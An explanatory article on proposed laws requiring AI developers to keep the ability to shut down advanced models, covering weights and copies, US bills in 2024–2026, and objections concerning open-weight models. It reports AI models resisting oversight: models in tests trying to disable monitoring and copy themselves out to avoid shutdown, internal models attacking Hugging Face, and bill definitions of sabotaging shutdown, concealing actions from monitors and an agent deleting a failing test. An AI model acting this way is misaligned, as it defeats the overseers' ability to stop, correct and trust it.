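# Requiring that an AI model can be fully shut down: definitions, verification and the kill-switch debate

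## What a trained model is and what it means to switch one off

A shutdown requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a legal duty on the developer of an advanced model to keep the technical means of stopping it. Legislators in California and the US Congress have proposed such duties since 2024. Journalists and politicians usually call any means of stopping an AI system in an emergency a "kill switch", whoever holds it. Supporters want the law to guarantee a shutdown capability, the standing ability to stop a model, which is separate from an order to use it. Opponents doubt that legislators can write such a mandate without hampering ordinary software. Other critics consider a developer's switch too weak and would rather be able to stop the chips and data centres on which every model runs.

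A trained model is awkward to regulate because it is a file that people can copy, alter and run in many places at once. Regulators therefore have to work out what must stop before anyone can check whether it has stopped.

### Training, weights and running copies

A neural network is a web of simple calculating units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. Engineers train the network by feeding it billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The largest stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

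Training produces the model weights, the numbers that, with a small amount of code, make up the model. The weights do nothing while stored on a disk. Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. An operator loads the weights into the memory of a set of chips, and the chips compute a reply to each request. Each such running process is an instance, and thousands of instances can run from the same set of weights at once. A copy is a stored or running duplicate of the weights. Ending an instance does not delete the stored copy, so the operator can load it again.

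A commercial AI product contains more than a model. GPT-5 is a model, for example, while ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. An AI agent also has a harness, a layer of software that lets a model plan, use tools and act on other computers with little supervision.

### Deriving one model from another

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. One team might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, and another might fine-tune the same model to remove its safeguards. Each team would end up with a new set of weights that differs somewhat from the original.

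Merging creates a new model by combining the weights of two or more existing models that share an internal layout. The simplest method is to average their corresponding weights. Merging needs no further training.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks the file by three quarters, with some loss of accuracy. The compressed model behaves much like the original, although the two files no longer match.

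Distillation trains a new "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its weights, so someone who can only send questions to a model can still distil it. Some researchers have done so with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In July 2026 senior Trump administration officials accused Chinese companies of copying abilities from Claude and ChatGPT this way. It was unknown, however, how much of the Chinese model Kimi's strength came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If a developer deleted every copy of a teacher model, its students would still run.

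### Where a single model exists

A closed frontier model is one of the most capable of its day, and its developer keeps the weights private. Training produces these weights on a cluster, where they are spread over thousands of chips. During the run, engineers save checkpoints, snapshots of the weights at intervals, so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware fault. A checkpoint from late in the run is nearly identical to the finished model. The developer also stores backups of the final version, often at another site.

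When a developer releases a model, the weights go to the servers that handle customers' requests. Some of these servers belong to the developer and others to cloud companies that resell the model. Customers then fine-tune the model, which creates new weights. If they do this through the developer's programming interface, the new weights normally stay on machines that the developer or a cloud partner runs.

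Private licensing can move the weights further from the developer's control. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses closed frontier weights, fine-tunes them for commercial cyber operations and runs the resulting agent on leased capacity in a shared data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but it gives the developer no operational control over the agent or the hardware.

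Developers may also send a model's weights to outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities. Many evaluators need only an account on the developer's interface. If an evaluator does receive the weights, the developer has one more holder to contact in an emergency.

A developer may also publish the weights for anyone to download and run, which makes the model open-weight. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as irreversible, whereas a developer who keeps a model closed can still open it later. After publication, the developer can no longer restrict access, monitor use or roll back the release. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can find a copy that someone else has stored or rehosted.

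A thief could also have a copy of the model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but says AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### The arithmetic of copying

Making another copy of a model costs almost nothing compared with training it. Take a model with one trillion parameters, which is another word for weights, at 8 bits each, and a link that carries 10 gigabits per second:

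- 1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 8 bits = 8,000,000,000,000 bits = 1 terabyte
- 8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 10,000,000,000 bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, is a one-terabyte file that fits on one ordinary drive. Copying it takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link and about two and a quarter hours over a link ten times slower. Quantisation to 4 bits halves the file to 500 gigabytes, which the faster link carries in under seven minutes. Developers of closed models seldom publish parameter counts, so a trillion is a round figure for illustration, but the order of magnitude is realistic. VentureBeat described the weights of Anthropic's model, Claude, as a terabyte-sized file when the company had roughly 300 employees.

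Running the copy is harder than keeping it. The model runs at a useful speed only if the full terabyte fits in the chips' memory. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes each, have 1.13 terabytes in total, which is barely enough for the weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that mainly well-resourced actors could misuse the largest open-weight models, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Even so, a server of eight chips is much smaller than a training cluster. Colgan and colleagues point out that the sites that could run a model are more numerous, smaller and less visible than the sites that could have produced it.

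### Five meanings of "off"

With so many copies and holders, "switching off a model" can refer to at least five different acts.

| Meaning of "off" | What stops | Can someone reverse it? | Can the developer do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End one process | A single instance | Yes, by starting another | Yes, on its own servers |
| Stop all inference | Every instance of the model | Yes, by reloading the weights | Only if no copy runs on other people's hardware |
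| Cut off users | Access from outside | Yes, by restoring accounts | Yes, for its direct customers; resellers and licensees may have to act for theirs |
| Stop training | Further changes to the weights | Yes, from the last checkpoint | Yes, for its own training runs |
| Delete the weights | Any future use of the deleted copies | Not once the last copy has gone | Only for the copies it holds |

Companies already sell tools for the smallest of these acts. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes "Agent Kill Switch", a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. It gives an operator several degrees of "off" within one customer's systems, from halting a single request, a session or an agent to halting a whole company account in an emergency. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs to keep working.

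Stopping a model does not always stop the agent that uses it. In the newspaper explainer *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, compares the model to an actor and the harness, the code that runs the model as an agent, to the stage and script. He says a harness can be as short as 20 to 30 lines of code and can switch to another company's model when its connection to the first one fails. He infers that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops. That goes too far when the harness is on a known machine, where someone can delete it, but he is right that the model's developer may have no access to that machine.

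If a company cuts off users' access to a model but keeps running it internally, this can look like a complete shutdown from outside. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, trace the attack to internal testing. Withdrawing products from customers would not have stopped the instances responsible. Stopping training is not a complete shutdown either, because versions already in service keep answering requests.

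Deletion is the only one of the five that can be final, but a single forgotten backup can undo it. Deletion also leaves the knowledge of how to build the model intact. RAND, the policy research organisation, notes that a company can centralise weights on secured servers, whereas the insights behind them exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A developer that deleted everything could train a similar model, though it would have to pay for most of the computing again.

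Once a model has left the developer's machines, only other people can stop it. Colgan and colleagues describe six escalating responses to an AI system that is out of control. The developer, with the firm deploying the system or its cloud provider, can carry out the first three: detecting the problem, revoking credentials or voluntarily disconnecting the system, and shutting down the model. Shutting down the model fails if copies already run on infrastructure the developer does not control. The remaining responses fall to the data centre operator, then to network companies, and finally to the electricity utility, the grid operator or the government.

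### The trouble with the word "switch"

An industrial emergency stop cuts the power to a single machine, which is in the same place as the danger, and whoever presses the button can see whether it worked. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, as saying, "In a factory, it's one big switch." For AI, he called the idea more an aspiration than a reality. Cutting the power to one server stops the instances running on it but doesn't affect copies of the model elsewhere.

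Several researchers think the metaphor does harm. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Hall that it is reductive to describe such a web of interconnected technologies as a single switch. Thierry Poibeau of the French research centre CNRS told AFP, in NDTV's *Can We Shut Down AI?*, that the image of one button is misleading because no single person controls AI as a whole. That is a sound objection to a switch for all AI, but it does not apply to a requirement that each developer be able to stop its own models. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point comes closer to the difficulty with a single model. She says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

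The metaphor fits some cases. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial to build ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a worldwide one is almost impossible. Hussein Abbass, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, divides the problem into three levels, according to NDTV. An emergency shutdown is possible in theory and practice for a centralised system entirely under its operator's control. Stopping everything is much harder at the other two levels, where AI programs have permission to act on other software, machines or whole systems. A closed model on its developer's own servers is therefore fairly similar to the factory machine, while an open-weight model with thousands of downloads is very different from it.

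ControlAI, a campaign group, acknowledges in its proposal *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that it wants less a physical switch than a set of procedures for quickly halting the development and use of advanced AI systems. Fortune (2024) used "kill switch" more broadly, for a pledge by companies to halt work on models that passed certain risk thresholds. A witness in Canada's Parliament used "off-switch" for the capacity to make, verify and enforce agreements to stop pushing the frontier of AI, and admitted that "branding is hard" (openparliament.ca). Two people can both support a kill switch but mean quite different acts, such as ending a single runaway process or halting training across the industry.

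### Chronology, 2024 to 2026

- **May 2024:** At a summit in Seoul, AI companies pledge not to develop or deploy models whose risks they cannot keep below set thresholds, though Fortune notes that the pledge has no legal force.
- **September 2024:** Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a California bill that would have mandated kill switches, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026).
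- **June 2026:** Two Anthropic models go into suspension.
- **July 2026:** Hugging Face announces the breach that OpenAI later attributes to its own models, and members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, would require frontier developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down advanced models.
- **September 2026:** Senator Rand Paul blocks Senator John Kennedy's attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, as told in News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

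## The case for requiring a shutdown capability by law

No US federal law requires AI developers to be able to stop their own models. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, wants to change that, as do two Republicans, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. Lieu and Moran introduced a bill in July 2026, and ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and several other campaign groups support it. Some of these supporters want American AI to accelerate and others fear that it could lead to human extinction, but they agree that developers should have a working way to stop their models before anyone needs it.

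### The supporters' argument

"We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions," Rep. Ted Lieu said in a statement from his office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). His examples are financial transactions, transport systems and cyber operations. If a chatbot gives bad advice, someone still has to act on it, and that person may notice the mistake. An agent that moves money or breaks into a server does the damage directly, often before anyone has read its output, so there may be time to stop it but not to correct it.

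Lieu and Moran cite the July attack on Hugging Face as proof that the danger is no longer theoretical. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, adds that in controlled tests advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid a shutdown. Such tests are weak evidence of how often deployed models would do the same. But the argument for a mandate does not depend on this evidence, because an agent that never resists shutdown can still do harm until someone stops it.

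Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down a system that malfunctions or slips out of control, a gap the bill would close. Congress has not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so state laws and general-purpose statutes govern the technology, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Roll Call reports that in June the Commerce Department restricted access to two Anthropic models only for foreign nationals, and Anthropic suspended them for everyone because it could not verify nationality in real time. The bill's sponsors overstate the order when they say the department "had to awkwardly use an export law to shut down" the models, but they have a fair point that the government should have a clearer power to deal with a safety problem than a trade rule.

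Companies have also made voluntary commitments. In 2023, according to the office of Sen. Sanders, which is promoting a much stricter bill, Anthropic undertook to pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards. The office claims that none of the leading companies has taken meaningful steps to honour such commitments. That is a campaigner's judgement, and OpenAI said after the Hugging Face breach that it was strengthening the protections around its training and evaluations. But a company can abandon a voluntary measure when a competitor gets ahead, and a legal duty would bind all the large developers at once.

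The most persuasive argument for a legal requirement is that companies need to prepare for a shutdown before an emergency. To stop a model, a company has to know which machines are running it, hold the credentials to end those processes, be able to reach its resellers and have settled who makes the decision. Engineers can arrange all of this in advance, but they could hardly do so while an agent is attacking someone's network. A government order to stop would achieve little if the company had no means of obeying. Steinhauser praises Lieu and Moran for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Adding a shutdown capability after the emergency had begun would be useless in the more extreme crisis that Kennedy described to the Senate. He said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could in the worst case put a model beyond effective human control, Anews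 reports.

Supporters also think the duty would be cheap for most developers. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, says it would even pay for itself. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he argues, and developers who can monitor and stop their agents will ship faster and win customers from those who can't. He gives no figures. A better reason to expect low costs is that most of what the bill demands is routine for a company that runs its model on its own servers. Such a company already closes accounts and restarts services, and Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in June. Costs would be higher where licensees or cloud partners hold the weights, so the estimate depends on which copies a "shutdown" must cover.

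The sponsors cite a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents, supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Their statement omits the question's wording and the sample size. A September AP-NORC poll found that 64% of Americans think AI has been developing too fast, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That shows unease about the pace of AI, but not whether voters would accept the interruptions a shutdown might cause.

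The coalition holds together partly because the proposal is modest. Moran says AI is going to keep advancing "and it should", and Beall calls the bill a braking system that would let American AI accelerate. Connor Leahy of ControlAI supports it as a step in the right direction and says more work is needed on the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI.

### The AI Kill Switch Act as procedure

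The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add a section to the Homeland Security Act of 2002. It would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to write rules and allow the Secretary to issue emergency orders. The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the department that protects civilian networks.

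The bill covers any system whose development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud computing prices. Developers that own their chips must also use the market price, even if their internal costs are lower. The test could loosen if cloud prices fall. Computing priced at $110 million when a model was developed would cost $88 million after a 20% drop, so the model could fall below the threshold unless the department fixed the date of the price.

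A company is covered only if it also operates the system or a product that incorporates it, offers the technology to others through a programming interface, hosted service or similar route, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Anyone who operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use is exempt. These tests exclude start-ups and university laboratories, but also a company that keeps a powerful model entirely to itself, and probably one that publishes weights for download and sells no service.

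The revenue test could exempt a new model in its first year, when the company has the least experience with it. This depends on what "such technology" means in the bill. If it means the particular model, one released in March 2027 would be exempt that year because it earned nothing in 2026. If it means the company's large models in general, revenue from older ones would count. CISA could settle this, because the bill requires it to update both definitions within 90 days and every year afterwards. In doing so, it must weigh the burden on small businesses, the national security risks, and how a developer makes its weights available.

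CISA's rule would require each company to maintain the technical capability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down" the technology. The company would also have to report any covered incident within 15 days of learning about it.

The sponsors' statement also describes a duty to be able to throttle a system, but the bill only requires CISA to consider mandating this. CISA must also consider other graduated measures, such as disabling a single capability, suspending the system, and moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version, and whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. A hospital or electricity company that relies on a model would have good reason to want the backup option in the final rule.

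**What counts as an incident.** The bill lists four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

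The bipartisan bill on AI kill switches would let the government issue an order before anyone is hurt, which supporters see as a strength. The bill's threshold of deaths or damage applies only to unintended conduct, not to loss of control. Its examples of lost control include a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights without permission. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* gives a narrower account, describing an order as available when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm.

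It also makes the category very wide. A coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. Nobody would shut down a model over that, and the bill allows only action proportionate to the incident. But the 15-day reporting duty has no such limit, so CISA's rule would have to specify which misbehaviour is too trivial to report, or companies would overwhelm the agency with reports.

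All four kinds of incident count only if they happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) This exclusion makes sense because researchers need to provoke bad behaviour without triggering a federal order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began in an internal test with a model that OpenAI had not released. The Act might therefore miss the event its sponsors cite. Lieu could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that a test is no longer controlled once the agent is inside another company's network. That reply addresses the testing exclusion, but not the problem that the company had not offered the model to anyone.

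**How an order would work.** An emergency under the Act would run as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take proportionate action, which can be anything from suspending one account to shutting down the system.
3. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and operating records, and notifies users and operators as far as practicable. It must then confirm to the Secretary that it has complied.
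4. The department verifies the company's confirmation by audit, remote data, on-site inspection or other forensic review. The Secretary also reports to Congress on the incident and the action ordered.
5. The company may petition the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours of the order, but the order stays in force meanwhile.
6. The Secretary has five days to decide on the petition, and silence counts as a refusal.
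7. The company may also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order, if it files within 60 days.

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the Act would let the government step in when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The emergency power is narrower in one respect, because the Secretary must first find that an incident has occurred. Credible risk appears only in the graduated measures that CISA must consider for its rule. The difference may be small in practice, since concealment from a monitor counts as an incident and may happen well before any catastrophe.

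The department would rely on the company to shut down its model, and the German broadcaster DW notes that even a successful Act would depend on the cooperation of profit-driven firms. The bill addresses this with a duty to confirm the shutdown and an audit. These checks matter because a company that loses money for every hour its model is off has an incentive to report success early. However, the Act sets no deadline for the audit and no standard of proof.

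The order has no expiry date, and it would harm the company before an appeal could be decided. If an order arrived at noon on a Monday, the company would have until noon on Wednesday to petition and might wait until noon the following Monday for an answer, with its product offline throughout. It could go to court sooner, and the bill doesn't prevent judges from pausing an order, but they wouldn't have to act quickly.

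The Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary rules, such as the duty to maintain the capability, and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. Either fine would require notice and an opportunity for a hearing. At the maximum fine for defying an order, a company that earns $500 million a year from its model would lose a year's revenue in 25 days. For a company that earns $50 billion, it would take nearly seven years. A court order is probably a more serious threat to the largest companies, and the Attorney General could seek one if the Secretary referred the case.

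A minor violation or technical defect does not count if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer that tests its switch and finds a fault would have time to repair it, and so has less reason to avoid testing.

CISA must issue the rule requiring a shutdown capability within 90 days of the Act becoming law, but it has 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. If the president signed the bill on 1 January 2027, the rule would be due on 1 April and the standards on 30 June.

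For up to three months, then, companies could be under a duty whose technical content nobody had specified, and auditors would have no common standard to apply. It would be more sensible to publish the standards before the rule or at the same time. One could argue that developers know their own systems best and should not wait for instructions. CISA could also give companies extra time within the rule, because the Act sets a deadline for issuing it but not for complying with it.

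### Who would hold the switch

Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to have a kill switch, but the developer, not the federal government, would be responsible for activating it, Anews reports. Kennedy calls the device "basically an emergency shut-off" and describes his bill as imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'*.

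His approach avoids giving officials a new power over private products, which should make it easier for Republicans to accept. The company also knows its systems better than any government department and can act within minutes. But the people deciding would be those with the most to lose from a shutdown. A developer might well stop an agent that was attacking the developer's own servers but hesitate to shut down its largest product over an ambiguous warning.

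The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) wrote the bill as a general framework for overseeing advanced AI, and it also covers audits and incident reports. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

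An order would begin as provisional, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. Once the provisional order was issued, the developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. If both sides took all the time allowed, the decision would come on day 40. The provisional order would lapse by day 45, leaving the Secretary five days to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time.

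| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Ground for an order | A covered incident has occurred | A model presents an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Size of model | Over $100 million of computing | Over 10²⁶ training operations |
| Minimum revenue | $500 million a year from the technology | None for emergency orders |
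| Unreleased models | Probably outside the Act | Included, as "internal use" or development |
| Length of an order | No limit stated | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| First challenge | Petition within 48 hours | Hearing request within 10 days |
| Court | D.C. Circuit | Federal district court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit |
| Maximum fine for defiance | $20 million a day | $10 million per violation per day |

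The FRONTIER Act is tougher on developers than the AI Kill Switch Act in some ways. It covers models that a company uses only internally, so it is better suited to an event like the Hugging Face breach. It bars courts from blocking a provisional order before a final one exists, except on constitutional grounds, and anyone who wilfully violates an order could go to prison for up to 10 years. But it also gives developers more protection. The Secretary must state the criteria for lifting the order, hand over the information behind it at a hearing and carry the burden of showing that the evidence is adequate. The AI Kill Switch Act has no comparable safeguards, and Congress could add them without weakening the duty to be ready.

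The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act does not itself require developers to work out in advance how they would carry out a suspension, so an official could order one from a company that had never done so. The two bills therefore complement each other, because the other bill provides for the capability and the FRONTIER Act sets out more carefully when the government may use it.

However, passing both bills as written would invite legal disputes in the middle of an emergency. The FRONTIER Act makes its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a developer's model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and any action outside that procedure would be unenforceable. A company under a Homeland Security order could argue that the department was really acting on such a risk and had used the wrong statute. The department would answer that its order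 rested on an incident that had already happened.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent systems rather than require a shutdown switch for them. Its definition of superintelligence includes the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Lieu's bill would let a developer sell a model that sometimes resisted shutdown, provided the developer could still stop it, while Sanders and Casar would treat that resistance as a reason to ban the model.

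### The position in Congress in December 2026

By mid-September the Senate had proposals from Kennedy, Sanders and Josh Hawley, but no timetable for a vote on any of them, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. On 16 September Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill quickly if no senator objects, but Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected.

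Paul said Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and he warned that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into tools that analyse prescriptions. The next day he told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He offered a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead, but Kennedy refused, saying another study would mean more delay.

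Paul's complaint about breadth has less force against the House bill. Its money tests would exclude nearly all medical software, although a prescription tool built on a frontier model could fall under the Act if its operator offered it to others and earned $500 million from it. His complaint about procedure is harder to dismiss, because such a mandate does need hearings. Kennedy doubted that his party wanted them, telling Fox News that Republican senators had "no appetite" to do anything.

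The House moved no faster. Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and members had only one more working week before leaving to campaign for the midterms, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

President Donald Trump has shifted his position without endorsing a mandate. On 14 September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and mocked industry leaders who asked for regulation, WLRN reports. Later that month he and the heads of six AI and chip companies signed an accord that provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety. The accord is voluntary and does not rule out future regulation, AP reports, but Trump has described the approach as "self-policing". Before the midterms he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority,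 as Giella (2026) recalls in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*.

Republicans lost both chambers in November, and Democrats will take control in January 2027. Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could pass his bill, H.R. 9917, before then, in the lame-duck session. On 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post in the House, which will give him a say over its agenda. The bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, Broadband Breakfast reported. If it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January, it will lapse and Lieu will have to reintroduce it.

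Agreement on a kill switch would not settle whether federal law should override state rules. Lieu accepts that a reasonable federal standard may displace them, but he says he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That list does not include a duty to maintain a shutdown capability, so a state could argue that it remained free to impose one. Under a summary that Trahan published on 19 November, state laws offering stronger protection would instead stand, but no new bill text had followed a week later.

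The new House will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 as a California state senator. The law firm Crowell & Moring says his federal agenda covers transparency and safety requirements, independently verified standards, fines and whistleblower protection. The FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. The firm expects bipartisan interest to create some openings for legislation, but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

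By 4 December Congress had still not agreed on the core of a bill, according to AP. Proposals included a kill switch, federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress because the public is paying more attention and states are passing their own laws. From January, Democrats can bring a bill to the floor without the support of Republican leaders. If Trump vetoed it, Lieu would need far more Republicans than Moran and Kennedy to reach the two-thirds majority required in both chambers to override him.

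## The case against a legal mandate

Most of the objections to a shutdown mandate date from 2024, when California came close to enacting one. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required the developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Computer scientists, investors and open-source programmers opposed the bill all summer, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The federal bills of 2026 have revived those arguments and prompted some new ones.

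Some critics think a mandate would outlaw useful work, and others think it would achieve too little. Legislators who narrow the mandate to address the first objection usually strengthen the second.

### Why a developer cannot recall published weights

The most serious technical objection is that developers have no reliable way to shut down copies of open-weight models that other people run. A weights file contains only numbers, not a program that could check with the developer's server before running. The user supplies the software that loads the file and can choose a version that never contacts the developer. If a developer added a daily online licence check to that software, one user could delete it and share the altered version with everyone else. Encrypting the weights wouldn't help much either, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them, and the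 computer's owner can copy them at that point.

The developer could still withdraw the licence. A bank or hospital would then have a legal reason to stop using the model and might well do so. A criminal would ignore the withdrawal, and the developer usually has no list of the people who downloaded the model.

If a shutdown duty covers every copy of a model, a developer breaks the law as soon as a stranger downloads one. The developer could comply only by never publishing the model, so the mandate would in effect ban open-weight release. A duty limited to the developer's own copies would leave the public ones running. Suppose a developer sells access to a model that 50,000 people have also downloaded. A shutdown order would cut off the paying customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong, and leave the 50,000 downloaded copies in place. Someone planning an attack would probably have chosen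 a downloaded copy, because a hosted service keeps records.

Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, raised the first half of this problem in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* He called it essentially impossible for companies that release their code to track what others change in it and to ensure that an "off switch" works. He accepted that the bill's authors had reduced the harm to open source but still expected a significant burden, especially for start-ups without Google's compliance resources.

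Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, predicted in a commentary for Fortune that the kill switch would "devastate the open-source community" (Li, 2024). She argued that programmers would write less code and collaborate less if they feared that someone might delete the software they had built on. She thought students would suffer badly, since they learn from open-weight models and already have far less data and computing power than the big companies.

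Li's argument depends on the bill covering downloaded copies. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that, as he understood the latest version, the requirement did not apply to open-source models once they had left the original developer's control. Brookings also described the switch as covering only instances under the developer's control. Li published her article on 6 August 2024, about three weeks before the State Assembly passed the bill, so she was probably criticizing a requirement that legislators had already narrowed. Under the narrower requirement, developers would not have had to delete a student's copy, which they had no means of doing anyway.

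Li's worry is more realistic for customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's interface. SB 1047's shutdown duty covered derived models in the developer's control, so those customers' versions would normally have been shut down along with the original. A start-up that wanted to avoid that risk could download an open model instead. A limited mandate might therefore make open weights more attractive to cautious businesses, the opposite of what Li feared.

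A different part of SB 1047 posed a greater threat to open release. Before making a large model public, a developer would have had to test whether the model, or a modified version of it, could cause "critical harm", according to *Regulating the Future* (2024), a guide to the bill by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Critical harms included mass casualties from certain weapons and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have forbidden release where the risk was unreasonable. The developer of a hosted model can correct a misjudgement by changing the model or closing accounts, but neither step affects copies of the weights that others have already downloaded.

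Supporters can reasonably treat this as the answer to the open-weights objection. If nobody can recall a model after release, its risks should be judged beforehand, and a shutdown duty only has to cover the copies the developer keeps. But tests measure only what people know how to do with a model at the time. If someone finds a dangerous modification two years later, the test will have missed it and the switch won't reach the released copies.

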